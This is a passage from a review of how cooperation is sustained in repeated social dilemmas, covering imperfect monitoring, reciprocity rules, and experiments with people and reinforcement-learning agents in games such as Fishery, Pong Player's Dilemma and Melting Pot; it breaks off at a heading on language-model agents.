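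When group members could also chat freely, the median contribution in continuous time quickly rose to 100% and stayed there. Chat helped less when members chose once a minute, and the median was less than half as high. In continuous time, members who broke an agreement among all four soon returned to it under pressure from the others. With once-a-minute choices, groups broke two of the three such agreements they made before the final stages. Pre-written messages such as "go left" and "stay still", which referred to the slider that set contributions, had no significant effect in either version. Each version had only five or six groups, so the evidence about these agreements is suggestive at best.

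Whether payoffs accumulate while people adjust their choices also matters. Oprea and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Robert Dorsey in which people could revise their contributions continuously, but only the final choice counted. Being able to revise did little to raise contributions in the standard public goods game, though it helped when the group had to reach a minimum total. In a later experiment, Robert Kurzban and colleagues made the interim choices partly binding, and final contributions rose. A choice that players can freely revise, and that has not yet earned or cost them anything, is a poor guide to what they will finally do.

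Payoffs usually change with group size. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) separated the effect of group size from that of payoffs. They kept a player's payoffs the same across group sizes when everyone cooperated, everyone defected, or one player acted differently from the rest. Participants played continuous games that ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. Mean cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, and groups of four or more rarely achieved full cooperation. In pairs with the same payoffs as in Bigoni and colleagues' earlier experiment, mean cooperation was 65.5%, close to the 66.9% in that experiment.

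Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to the risk that at least one member will defect. Suppose each player either defects throughout or plays GRIM, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If every other player is 80% likely to play GRIM, a GRIM player has an 80% chance of lasting cooperation in a pair but only a 17% chance in a group of nine, because all eight others must also play GRIM. In Capraro and Halpern's theory of translucent players, a larger group can favour contributing, but the theory assumes that players start out intending to cooperate. The larger groups in these experiments had difficulty establishing that intention.

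People cooperated much less when they could choose intermediate levels of cooperation than when they had only two options. In theory, a sliding scale lets players start with a small step and build up cooperation while risking little, but too few were willing to raise their level first. This seriously limits how widely the results for pairs apply, since real fishers can exceed their catch limits by any amount.

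Players in all these continuous-time experiments saw accurately and almost immediately what the others were doing, although in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's larger groups they saw only how many had defected, not who. Bigoni and colleagues warn that when players observe each other imperfectly, acting more often may make cooperation harder or even impossible.

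## How can a player reciprocate actions it cannot see?

A conditional cooperator cooperates only while its partner appears to. Quick responses help such players when each can see exactly what the other is doing, as in the continuous-time experiments with pairs. But Ann can't see into Ben's hold, so she must judge him by ambiguous signs such as half-empty nets.

A player can go wrong by punishing a partner who has held back, or by carrying on as normal when the partner has overfished. Stricter rules punish more innocent partners but let fewer cheats escape. Under GRIM, the strictest possible rule, a player permanently stops cooperating after one bad sign. If bad signs appear in 10% of the seasons in which both players hold back, two GRIM players will cooperate for only ten seasons on average, even though neither cheats first.

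Game theorists use "monitoring" for what a player learns about another's past actions. Imperfect monitoring is public if all players see the same noisy signal, and private if each sees its own signal.

### When everyone sees the same bad sign

In the classic model of public monitoring, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the firms in a cartel agree to limit their output. They all see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price could mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. The firms abandon the agreement for a while whenever the price falls below a set level.

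No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats, and all the firms know this. They still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. The threat is credible because every firm has seen the same low price and expects the others to raise their output, so raising its own output is each firm's most profitable response.

Suppose that Ann and Ben face the standard Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), and that the harbour office publishes a report on fish stocks after each season. The report is bad with probability 0.1 if both held back and 0.5 if one of them overfished. Overfishing gains a player 1 and raises the chance of a bad report by 0.4, so the threat of a bad report deters it only if a bad report lowers each player's future payoffs by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. But bad reports also follow 10% of the seasons in which both held back, so this punishment lowers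 each player's average payoff by 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 a season. They can't average more than 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 each, however patient they are.

The loss arises because both players suffer whenever the report is bad. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can achieve almost any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. The central condition is that signals must help distinguish one player's deviations from another's. A single report on the whole bay can't show who overfished, but if separate reports for the east and west showed who probably had, the agreement could make that player give something up to the other instead of punishing both.

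### Why waiting can help

A bad report is five times as likely if Ben overfished as if he held back. If the reports are independent from season to season, five bad ones in a row are 5⁵, or 3,125, times as likely if he always overfished as if he always held back. Suppose Ann initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Ben always overfishes. One bad report raises this to about 5%, and five in a row raise it to 97%.

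But even a constant defector produces five bad reports in a row only 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. Players who punish only after such a run will almost never punish a cooperator, but they will rarely punish a defector either. Punishing after at least three bad reports out of five is a better compromise. The next table compares these rules, assuming that players are very patient and see the reports only at the end of each five-season block.

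| Punish after | Chance if both cooperate | Chance if one always defects | Loss needed to deter one defection | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad report for a single season | 10% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Three or more bad reports in five seasons | 0.9% | 50% | 51 | 2.91 |
| Five bad reports in five seasons | 0.001% | 3% | 25,000 | 2.95 |

Pooling the reports loses less to false alarms but requires a much harsher punishment. Cheating in one season of the five raises the chance of three bad reports only from 0.9% to 2.8%, so the penalty must be large enough for that small extra risk to deter cheating. The last rule is useless in practice because each player loses about 2 a season when cooperation ends, so a loss of 25,000 is possible only if they expect to fish together for more than 12,000 seasons.

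The players must also not see any reports before the block ends. Under the last rule, one good report rules out punishment for that block, so players who saw one after the first season could overfish freely for the rest of it. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting information sooner. Under imperfect monitoring, greater patience still helps cooperation, but the other two can harm it.

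### Slow and fast reactions in the laboratory

In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) tested this theory on 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma in periods of 0.15 seconds. In each period, each player earned 15 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 points and the cooperator earned none. Players saw only a line on the screen, not their partner's actions or their own earnings. The line rose with probability 3/4 in each period if both were cooperating and 1/2 otherwise. A match lasted 700 periods on average, a little under two minutes.

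Some pairs saw the line move in real time, and others saw its movements only at the end of each 15-second block. In theory, players who respond only to what they have both seen can't average more than 10 points per period in real time, but can average more than 14.5 when the information is delayed. But delay made the students cooperate less, lowering their cooperation rate by 10 percentage points from about 56% in real time.

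The researchers also slowed the game down to one period per second, which theory suggests could reduce cooperation. Nobody can respond within 0.15 seconds, so players in the fast game have to watch several movements of the line before they can act, which pools the signals. In the slow game, they can respond to every movement. Cooperation was 3 points lower in the slow game, but the difference was not statistically significant.

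Letting players announce their plans between blocks raised cooperation by 11 points. With announcements and no delay, average payoffs significantly exceeded the theoretical limit of 10, which announcements should not have affected.

Most of the harm from delay came at the very start. Once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for the players' first choices, the effect of delay on mutual cooperation was no longer statistically significant. People may have been reluctant to start cooperating when they would see nothing for 15 seconds. Frequent information, even if noisy, may also reassure players in a way that the theory ignores. The researchers point out that a nineteenth-century American railroad cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, published its members' statistics every week instead of saving them up.

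Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, also varied how often players could change their actions under imperfect monitoring. Without communication, collusion was rare at every speed. With communication, it was more common, and most frequent at an intermediate speed. That peak fits the idea that slow responses make cheating more profitable and fast ones rest on too little evidence, but it appeared only with communication.

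### When each player sees a different sign

Now suppose there is no public report. After each season, Ann and Ben each get a private sign of what the other did. Each sign is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of common information.

If both plan to play GRIM, Ann expects Ben to cooperate in the first season, so she concludes that a bad sign is an error. Ben has probably had a good sign about her and is about to cooperate again, so punishing him would probably lead him to punish her in return. If she cares enough about the future, she does better to ignore the bad sign. But if Ben knows that she will ignore it, he can overfish. Bagwell's example of the market leader has much the same problem, because a follower who is certain of the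 leader's plan dismisses any report to the contrary.

One solution is a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has seen. As *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) explains, neither player then needs to work out what the other believes. A simple version is a form of generous tit for tat. Suppose another season follows with probability 0.9. Ben starts by cooperating. He cooperates again after a good sign, and with probability 0.54 after a bad one.

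Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff in the current season by 1, whatever Ben does that season. It also raises the chance that he gets a good sign from 10% to 90%, which makes him 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate next season. His cooperation adds 3 to her payoff, and there is a 90% chance of a next season, so she can expect to gain 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, or 1. This equals what she loses by cooperating, so every plan earns her the same, including following Ben's rule herself. If both follow it, each can expect a total of 28.75 over a game that lasts ten seasons on average, close to the 30 from unbroken cooperation.

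The rule gives Ann no positive reason to cooperate, because a constant defector also earns 28.75 against a player who follows it. When two constant defectors meet, each earns 10, while a rule-follower who meets one earns only 3.75. A few defectors in a population of rule-followers would therefore do slightly better than everyone else and spread. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proves that this problem is general. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium except mutual defection fails even a mild test of stability. Cooperation can be stable if the players' private signals are closely correlated, or if they can tell each other what they saw. Heller leaves open whether it can be stable with independent signals and no communication.

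The rule is also finely tuned, because the 54% is right only when the probability of another season is exactly 0.9. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies a stricter kind of equilibrium, which must still hold however much more patient the players become.

People don't seem to play belief-free strategies. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate, whereas a belief-free player should retaliate less severely. If Ben's signals are right 90% of the time, he has to be 46 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad sign than after a good one, but only 41 points less likely if they are right 95% of the time.

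### Judging a partner by results

Theorists of repeated games mostly ask whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) instead proposes a rule that a program can follow in a game with many small steps. The player ignores what its partner does and looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates if it has earned about as much as it would expect with a cooperative partner, and otherwise it defects.

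The player needs a cooperative policy and a defecting one. Let ρ_CC be its average reward per step when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. The threshold is

(1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the player is. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0. If α is 0.1, Ann cooperates as long as her average is above 2.7.

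Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the rule has two properties in the long run:

- If the partner always cooperates, both players earn the average reward of mutual cooperation. Bad luck may push Ann below her threshold for a time, but her lead over it eventually grows too large for bad luck to wipe out.
- If the partner's conduct keeps Ann's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. Ann ends up defecting all the time, and the partner has no better reply than to defect too.

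The proof requires several assumptions. Average rewards must settle at a level that does not depend on how the game began, which would not be true of a fishery that could collapse permanently. Any cooperative policy must work with any other, so that players don't fail just because they cooperate in different ways. Mutual defection must be an equilibrium that gives both players less reward than mutual cooperation. A player facing a steady cooperator must also not lose by defecting some of the time. This last assumption fails, for example, if players cooperate by walking to one side of a room and defect by walking to the other, because a player who keeps switching gets stuck in the middle. For such games, the researchers suggest using two thresholds, one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation.

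The two properties leave a gap that Ben can exploit. If he overfishes in slightly less than 10% of seasons, Ann's average stays above 2.7, so she keeps cooperating. He averages almost 3.1, compared with 3 if he always held back. Greater leniency protects honest partners from bad luck but also allows more of this petty cheating.

### Fishing on both sides of a lake

A real game is too short for long-run averages to settle, so the threshold has to change as the game goes on. Peysakhovich and Lerer's program works as follows:

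1. Before the game, it learns a defecting policy by playing against itself for its own reward, and a cooperative policy by playing for the sum of both players' rewards.
2. During the game, it runs a batch of simulated games in which both players cooperate, and another in which it cooperates and the partner defects. It advances them all by one step for each step of the real game.
3. It takes a low result from the cooperative batch, such as the total that only the worst tenth fall below, and blends it with the average from the other batch, using α as the weight.
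4. If its own total so far is below this number, it defects in the next step. Otherwise it cooperates.

They tested the program in a game called Fishery. Two players live on opposite sides of a lake, and each sees only its own half, a five-by-five grid. Young fish appear at random on both sides, swim across and mature on the way. A player earns 1 for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one, so cooperating means letting the young fish go.

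If one fish hatches on each side and the players miss none, the payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both let the young fish go and 1 if both catch them. If only one lets them go, that player gets 0 and the other gets 1 + 3 = 4. Neither can see what the other catches, but a player who keeps finding mature fish has good evidence that its partner is letting the young ones go.

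The researchers trained 50 pairs of players for their own reward, who caught everything, and 50 pairs for the joint reward, who let the young fish go. Players who used the threshold rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. They also did well with copies of themselves. A player who has caused a breakdown in cooperation can restore it sooner by leaving its partner extra fish, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

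### Judging a partner by its actions

When a partner's actions are visible, a player can respond to them before their consequences arrive. Earlier the same year, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had proposed such a rule, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. The rule uses the same two trained policies. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the program simulates the future from both the partner's actual move and the cooperative one. It adds the difference in the partner's expected reward to a running total. When the total passes a limit, the program defects just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then starts cooperating again.

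The researchers prove that a perfectly informed partner does best to cooperate with this program if the simulations have no errors and the partner would lose enough from a permanent breakdown compared with what it could gain from any single move.

Judging an action by its expected effect matters because two cooperators may do the same job in different ways. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their rule, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, with a version of GRIM that defected forever after any unexpected move by its partner. In Coins, a game in which players can collect their own coins or take each other's, two unconditional cooperators earned 68 points each. Two players using approximate Markov tit-for-tat earned 63, but two GRIM players earned only 2, hardly different from constant defectors. The networks had learned slightly different ways of cooperating, and any difference triggered GRIM's permanent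 defection.

The researchers compared their two rules in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Cooperators gently hit the ball back and forth without scoring. Both players see the whole screen, so either rule can work. They also tried a risky version with the same average harm, in which a player who conceded usually lost nothing but one time in ten lost 20 points. Games in this version lasted 1,000 steps.

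| Version | Rule | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Standard | Judge by rewards | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard | Judge by actions | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky | Judge by rewards | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
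| Risky | Judge by actions | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard version, the reward-based rule did at least as well as the action-based one and needed much less computation. In the risky version, it failed because partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting against it than by cooperating, but they still did better by cooperating with a player using the action-based rule. A player who concedes ten points has a 35% chance of losing nothing, so its rewards may not reflect a partner's defection until much of the game is over.

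In the risky version, two players using the action-based rule earned 3.6 points less than if nobody had scored. They may have punished each other by mistake, because rare, large losses take many simulations to estimate accurately. The rule also can't be used in Fishery, where players can't see their partner's actions.

Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good player would have to combine both kinds of evidence. People seem to give more weight to results. The researchers cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one player divided money by choosing between two dice, one likely to give an equal split and the other an unequal one. Other players' responses depended heavily on the result of the roll, although only the choice of die showed what the first player had intended.

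### Accusation as a statistical test

These programs date from 2017 and set their thresholds by simulation and tuning. More recent theory treats the decision to punish as a formal statistical test. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have agreed to choose their actions at random with set probabilities, for instance by each fishing the best spot on half of all days, chosen at random. Each player sees what the other did every day but not the probabilities the other used. They cooperate until a test shows that somebody has probably broken the agreement, then punish permanently. The paper compares this to anti-doping authorities, which track an athlete's blood values over time and act when natural variation no longer explains them.

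One of the two kinds of test they analyse keeps a running measure of the evidence and may stop at any time. With the harbour reports, for example, a player could start a score at 1, multiply it by 5 after every bad report and by 5/9 after every good one, and punish if it ever reaches 100. If both players always hold back, the average score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long they play. If one player overfishes every season, the score reaches 100 in about ten seasons.

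Capitaine and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can sustain cooperation, but only against players who cheat at a steady rate from the beginning. Timing matters because fifty honest seasons typically push the harbour score so low that a player could then overfish for about 45 seasons before it reached 100. Peysakhovich and Lerer's rule has a similar weakness. It compares a player's total reward since the start of the game with a threshold, so a long period of cooperation builds up a reserve that the partner can exploit.

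The other test examines each block of rounds separately, so a good record in earlier blocks cannot hide later cheating. The researchers show that credible threats based on this test deter every kind of cheating. But each new block adds another chance of a false alarm. If two honest players used the rule of three bad reports in five, which gives a false alarm in 0.9% of blocks, they would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 blocks. Players therefore must choose between a firm limit on wrongful punishment and protection against cheats who time their cheating strategically.

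Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) also designed a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with imperfect public monitoring and correlated signals to study how people choose strategies when signals are noisy. Some experiments that pair people with AI have no such noise. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for example, a person and an AI player see each other's true actions after every round.

Players affected by a hidden action can also report it to others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), players take turns as donors, who can help a recipient at a cost c to themselves and a benefit b to the recipient. The recipient can then post a public message about how the donor behaved. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' discount factor is at least c/b, the same condition as when everyone sees everything. The argument is simplest when recipients tell the truth, because donors can then treat a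 reported defection like one they saw themselves, whereas a false report can get a donor punished who did nothing wrong.

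## Do trained agents learn to read each other's early actions?

Peysakhovich and Lerer's programs reciprocate because their designers programmed them to, but an agent that learns only from its own rewards has to discover that its partner is worth watching. The "in the matrix" games can be used to study this, because players choose to cooperate or defect by gathering tokens, often in sight of each other. These games belong to Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of more than 50 multi-agent games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules in detail.

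### Choosing by gathering

In the two-player version, an encounter goes as follows:

1. Each player starts with one green "cooperate" token and one red "defect" token.
2. The players walk around a map and pick up more tokens. Each sees nine squares ahead, one behind and five to either side. Each knows which tokens it holds itself but not which ones the other holds.
3. Either player can fire a beam at the other. If the beam hits, the game compares their tokens and pays them both.
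4. Both players leave the map for five steps, then return with one token of each colour.

An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, and trained players usually have more than 50 encounters in that time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, but players can cooperate partially by collecting a mix of tokens. If x is the green share of a player's tokens and y is the green share of the partner's, the player gets 1 + 4y − x − xy. The table shows the payoffs when each player has picked up five tokens of one colour.

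| Ann gathers | Ben gathers | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Green | Red | 0.59 | 4.16 |
| Red | Red | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Gathering takes time, so a player can see what the other is collecting before they have finished. Suppose Ann has already picked up five green tokens when she sees Ben pick up his second red one. She gets 0.59 if she waits until he has picked up five, 0.93 if she fires at once, and 1.00 if she picks up five red tokens herself while he completes his five. She would have got 1.41 by gathering red from the start, but she can't throw her green tokens away, so they act like the penalty for changing nets in the two-step game.

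A player can also gather green tokens in view and red ones out of view. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a rock-paper-scissors version of the game in which a player can sometimes see what its partner is starting to do and counter it, so players have a reason to feint. One test opponent watches what the agent gathers and collects the counter to it. A good agent would therefore head for rock, let the opponent collect paper, and then take scissors.

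The tokens missing from the map are a clue to what an unseen partner has taken. This clue matters most in one-shot rock-paper-scissors, where each player sees only five by five squares.

### What can the tokens reveal?

Melting Pot tests trained agents with partners they have never met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these partners include unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat players, GRIM players (some of whom overlook the first defection), and players who defect until the agent retaliates.

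Watching a partner's tokens is of limited use in these tests. An unconditional cooperator and a player using GRIM both gather green tokens, and they differ only in how they would respond to a defection. Over 50 encounters, if every player commits fully to one colour in each, constant defection earns 250 against an unconditional cooperator but only 54 against GRIM, while constant cooperation earns 150 against either. An agent who sees its partner gathering green should therefore defect only if it thinks the partner is at least 49% likely to be an unconditional cooperator. It can find out for certain by defecting, but a partner using GRIM would then defect in every later encounter.

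The tokens are more informative in the Stag Hunt (here R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 2), where a player should match its partner, and in Chicken (R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0), where it should do the opposite. This version of Chicken is not strictly a social dilemma, because T + S (7) is greater than 2R (6).

### What the first agents learned

Agapiou and colleagues trained several kinds of agent for a billion steps on each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games, agents trained to maximise the group's average reward did better in the tests than agents trained to maximise their own. In the rock-paper-scissors games, agents did little better against unfamiliar opponents than a program that acted at random.

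The researchers also trained some agents directly against the test opponents to estimate the best possible score. Even then, their standard learner did no better than chance in five of the nine tests in the repeated rock-paper-scissors game. In all five, the opponent's choice varied between episodes or encounters. The learner did better than chance when the opponent always made the same choice. An agent can learn to beat an opponent that always plays rock without looking at it, but if the opponent is equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors, an agent that ignores it can expect to break even.

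Another learner, OPRE, did well in the same five tests. During training, the part of OPRE that evaluates situations also received the opponent's observations. This may have helped OPRE link its own observations to the opponent's actions, but its network also had a different structure, so the extra information may not be the reason for its success.

### Training with more varied partners

Agents may ignore their partners because the partners they train with all behave alike. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this idea by training four partners with different attitudes to each other's rewards. Each partner maximised

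own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ,

where θ was −15°, 0°, 60° or 75°. The first partner was slightly competitive, the second was selfish, and the last two gave the other player's reward more weight than their own. The researchers then trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible against all four, and compared it with an agent trained against four selfish partners.

In the Stag Hunt, the agent with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to do the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected. Each of the varied partners had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the agent did, so defection was the best reply to both kinds of partner in this game.

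The next table gives the agents' average scores in Melting Pot's tests, scaled so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners | Trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 1.000 |

Adapting to the partner helped slightly in the Stag Hunt but not in Chicken. Madhushani and colleagues explain that in Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners did better against unconditional cooperators, but most of the test partners tended to defect. Against partners who cooperated about 40% of the time, the agent trained with selfish partners yielded more often and earned more.

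These agents responded to their partners in the two games where doing so helps within a single encounter. But this finding comes from comparing how often the agent and each partner cooperated over many encounters. The agents had memory, so they could have produced the same pattern by remembering how earlier encounters with the partner had turned out, without looking at the tokens. The results therefore don't show that the agents read their partners' early actions.

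### Memory and partners who are still learning

Some agents anticipate how their partner will learn and treat its future behaviour as something they can influence, an approach called opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memory that this approach requires. "History" covers the current episode and allows strategies such as tit for tat, while "context" covers earlier episodes and shows how the partner has changed as it learned.

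Their method, Shaper, keeps both kinds of memory in one network. They compared it with two older methods, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, in the "in the matrix" Prisoner's Dilemma, pairing each method with a partner that learned in the ordinary way. M-FOS divides the two kinds of memory between two networks, and the Good Shepherd has no memory beyond what it currently observes.

| Method | Agent's reward per episode | Partner's reward per episode |
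|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS (better version) | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

All three methods escaped mutual defection, but with the two older ones, the partner earned much more than the agent. Khan and colleagues conclude that both kinds of memory are necessary. But in the simpler Coin Game, the Good Shepherd earned more than Shaper, 5.4 against 4.6. The researchers argue that flaws in the game let simple strategies succeed, which makes it a poor test of shaping.

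*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) varies only the length of an agent's memory, though not in a social dilemma. Two agents with noisy observations cross a grid to a goal and incur a penalty if they share a square. Agents that used only their latest observation failed to learn a route to the goal, and their combined reward was about −19. The reward rose to 5.15 with two observations and 5.32 with three. Most of the benefit came from comparing the present with the moment before, which an agent would also need to do to see where its partner was heading.

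### When knowing the partner prevents cooperation

More information about a partner can also make cooperation harder to learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple program chosen at random. The program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the play so far what kind of partner they faced.

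These agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then repeated the training but told the agents at the start of each episode who their partner was. They described a simple program by its five probabilities and a learning agent only by a label identifying it as one. Agents trained this way ended up in mutual defection, as did agents trained only against another learning agent.

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a chain of three effects, each of which they tested separately:

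1. Agents who trained against many different programs learned to adapt to a new partner within an episode.
2. The researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means behaving so that the other player does best to cooperate even though the extortioner takes the larger share.
3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

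An agent that already knows its partner's identity has no need to adapt during the episode, so the partner can't influence it by rewarding or punishing its actions. This is consistent with program equilibrium, where players cooperate because they can read in each other's code how the other will respond to defection. An agent that sees only an identity label learns just that its partner is a learning agent.

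This experiment nearly isolates the effect of information, since the payoffs and the mixture of partners stayed the same. But the agents chose simultaneously in each round, so they inferred a partner's strategy from past moves rather than reading a choice in progress. The result held across ten training runs for each of two learning methods, one of them standard.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another experiment in which extra information helped. Its agents share a single network and observe only recent actions. Seeing four neighbours cooperate may be a sign of stable cooperation early in training, but later it may be a brief accident among defectors. The researchers let agents also observe how far training had progressed and how often agents were trying random actions in order to learn. Without any change to the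 learning method, this delayed the collapse of cooperation and in some settings partly reversed it. The added facts helped agents interpret their neighbours' actions but did not make those actions easier to see.

### Narrowing the view

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* compares full and partial views in two standard group dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest. The partial view is a window of 15 by 15 squares, which covers at most half of the map in Cleanup and 37% in Harvest. Each agent's preferences depend on the other agents' rewards, which it can't observe. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions, and estimates their rewards as what it would have earned in their place.

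The effect of the partial view depended on how agents used these estimates. One method gives an agent's actions more credit when the other agents' situations improve. With the partial view, agents trained this way produced as much in Cleanup as with the full view, and in Harvest they still produced several times as much as purely selfish learners. In Cleanup, giving them memory increased production further and made the division of rewards more equal.

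Another method penalises an agent for being ahead of or behind the others, counting both what each has earned and what it is likely to earn. With the full view in Cleanup, the group was unusually fair: each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. With the partial view, cooperation collapsed. Agents estimated current rewards as accurately as before, but their forecasts of future rewards were misleading because each agent saw a different part of the map from the agents it was judging. They therefore responded to inequalities that did not exist.

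Removing the forecasts partly restored cooperation, and adding them to agents that could observe everyone's true rewards destroyed cooperation among them too. This is good evidence that the forecasts caused the breakdown. The comparison between full and partial views is less well controlled, because the agents with the partial view were retuned and trained for seven million steps instead of five million.

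The size of the window is also an imperfect measure of how much agents see of each other, because the same window can hide a partner in one layout and show it in another. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports how often an agent's partner was visible in a cooperative game called Burrito-PO. With a window of three by three squares, the partner was never visible in one of the layouts. With a large enough window, it was visible almost all the time, so the game hardly differed from one with a full view. The researchers chose seven by seven squares, which left the partner visible some of the time in every layout.

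### Recognising who did what

An agent may see an action without knowing whose it was. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) tests the effect of recognizing other players in Cleanup, with both people and trained agents. The 120 human participants played in groups of five. An earlier version, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), explains that each group played seven episodes with identifiable players and seven with anonymous ones. Half the groups started with each condition. In both conditions, players had only a local view of the game and earned half a penny per point.

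People contributed substantially more when others could identify them, and their groups earned more (p < 0.0001 for both). Every group played under both conditions, in varying order, so this is strong evidence that being recognisable increased cooperation.

Trained agents also contributed more when they were identifiable, but the researchers had given them a motive to earn a good reputation. Their behaviour therefore supports the researchers' explanation of what people did, but does not show that agents trained only on their own rewards would learn to protect a reputation.

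### Changing rewards instead of information

Much current work on trained agents in social dilemmas changes whose rewards an agent values without changing what it can observe. In Gao and Ventresca's (2026) *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, agents in Harvest and Cleanup belong to a network and receive a bonus based on the rewards of certain neighbours. Some agents count all their direct neighbours, some count only neighbours in the same closed triangle, and some count those on the shortest path to the best-connected agent. These preferences changed how often agents attacked each other in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. The network did not affect which other agents an agent could see.

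SocialJax, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, also keeps the view fixed. It includes a Prisoner's Dilemma "in the matrix" game, and its agents can keep all their own rewards, share all rewards equally, or exchange a fixed proportion. In a two-player game, for example, each might keep four fifths of its reward and give the rest to the other.

The benchmark measures cooperation in this game by how many green tokens agents collect. This measures agents' early actions, but not whether they respond to each other's. An agent that always collects green tokens could score the same as one that collects them only after seeing its partner do so.

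None of these experiments changes only whether an agent can see what its partner is gathering. Such an experiment would be much quicker to run in SocialJax, where training is at least 50 times as fast as with Melting Pot on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip. Researchers could train two sets of agents with the same rewards, memory and window, but in one set make players invisible to each other while they gather tokens. They would also have to replace each token as soon as a player took it, or the gaps on the map would reveal what the partner had taken. To test whether the agents who could see their partners had learned to read them, the researchers could then change the colour of a partner's first few tokens and check whether the agent's next choice changed before the two met.

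## Do language-model agents respond to what they see of one another?

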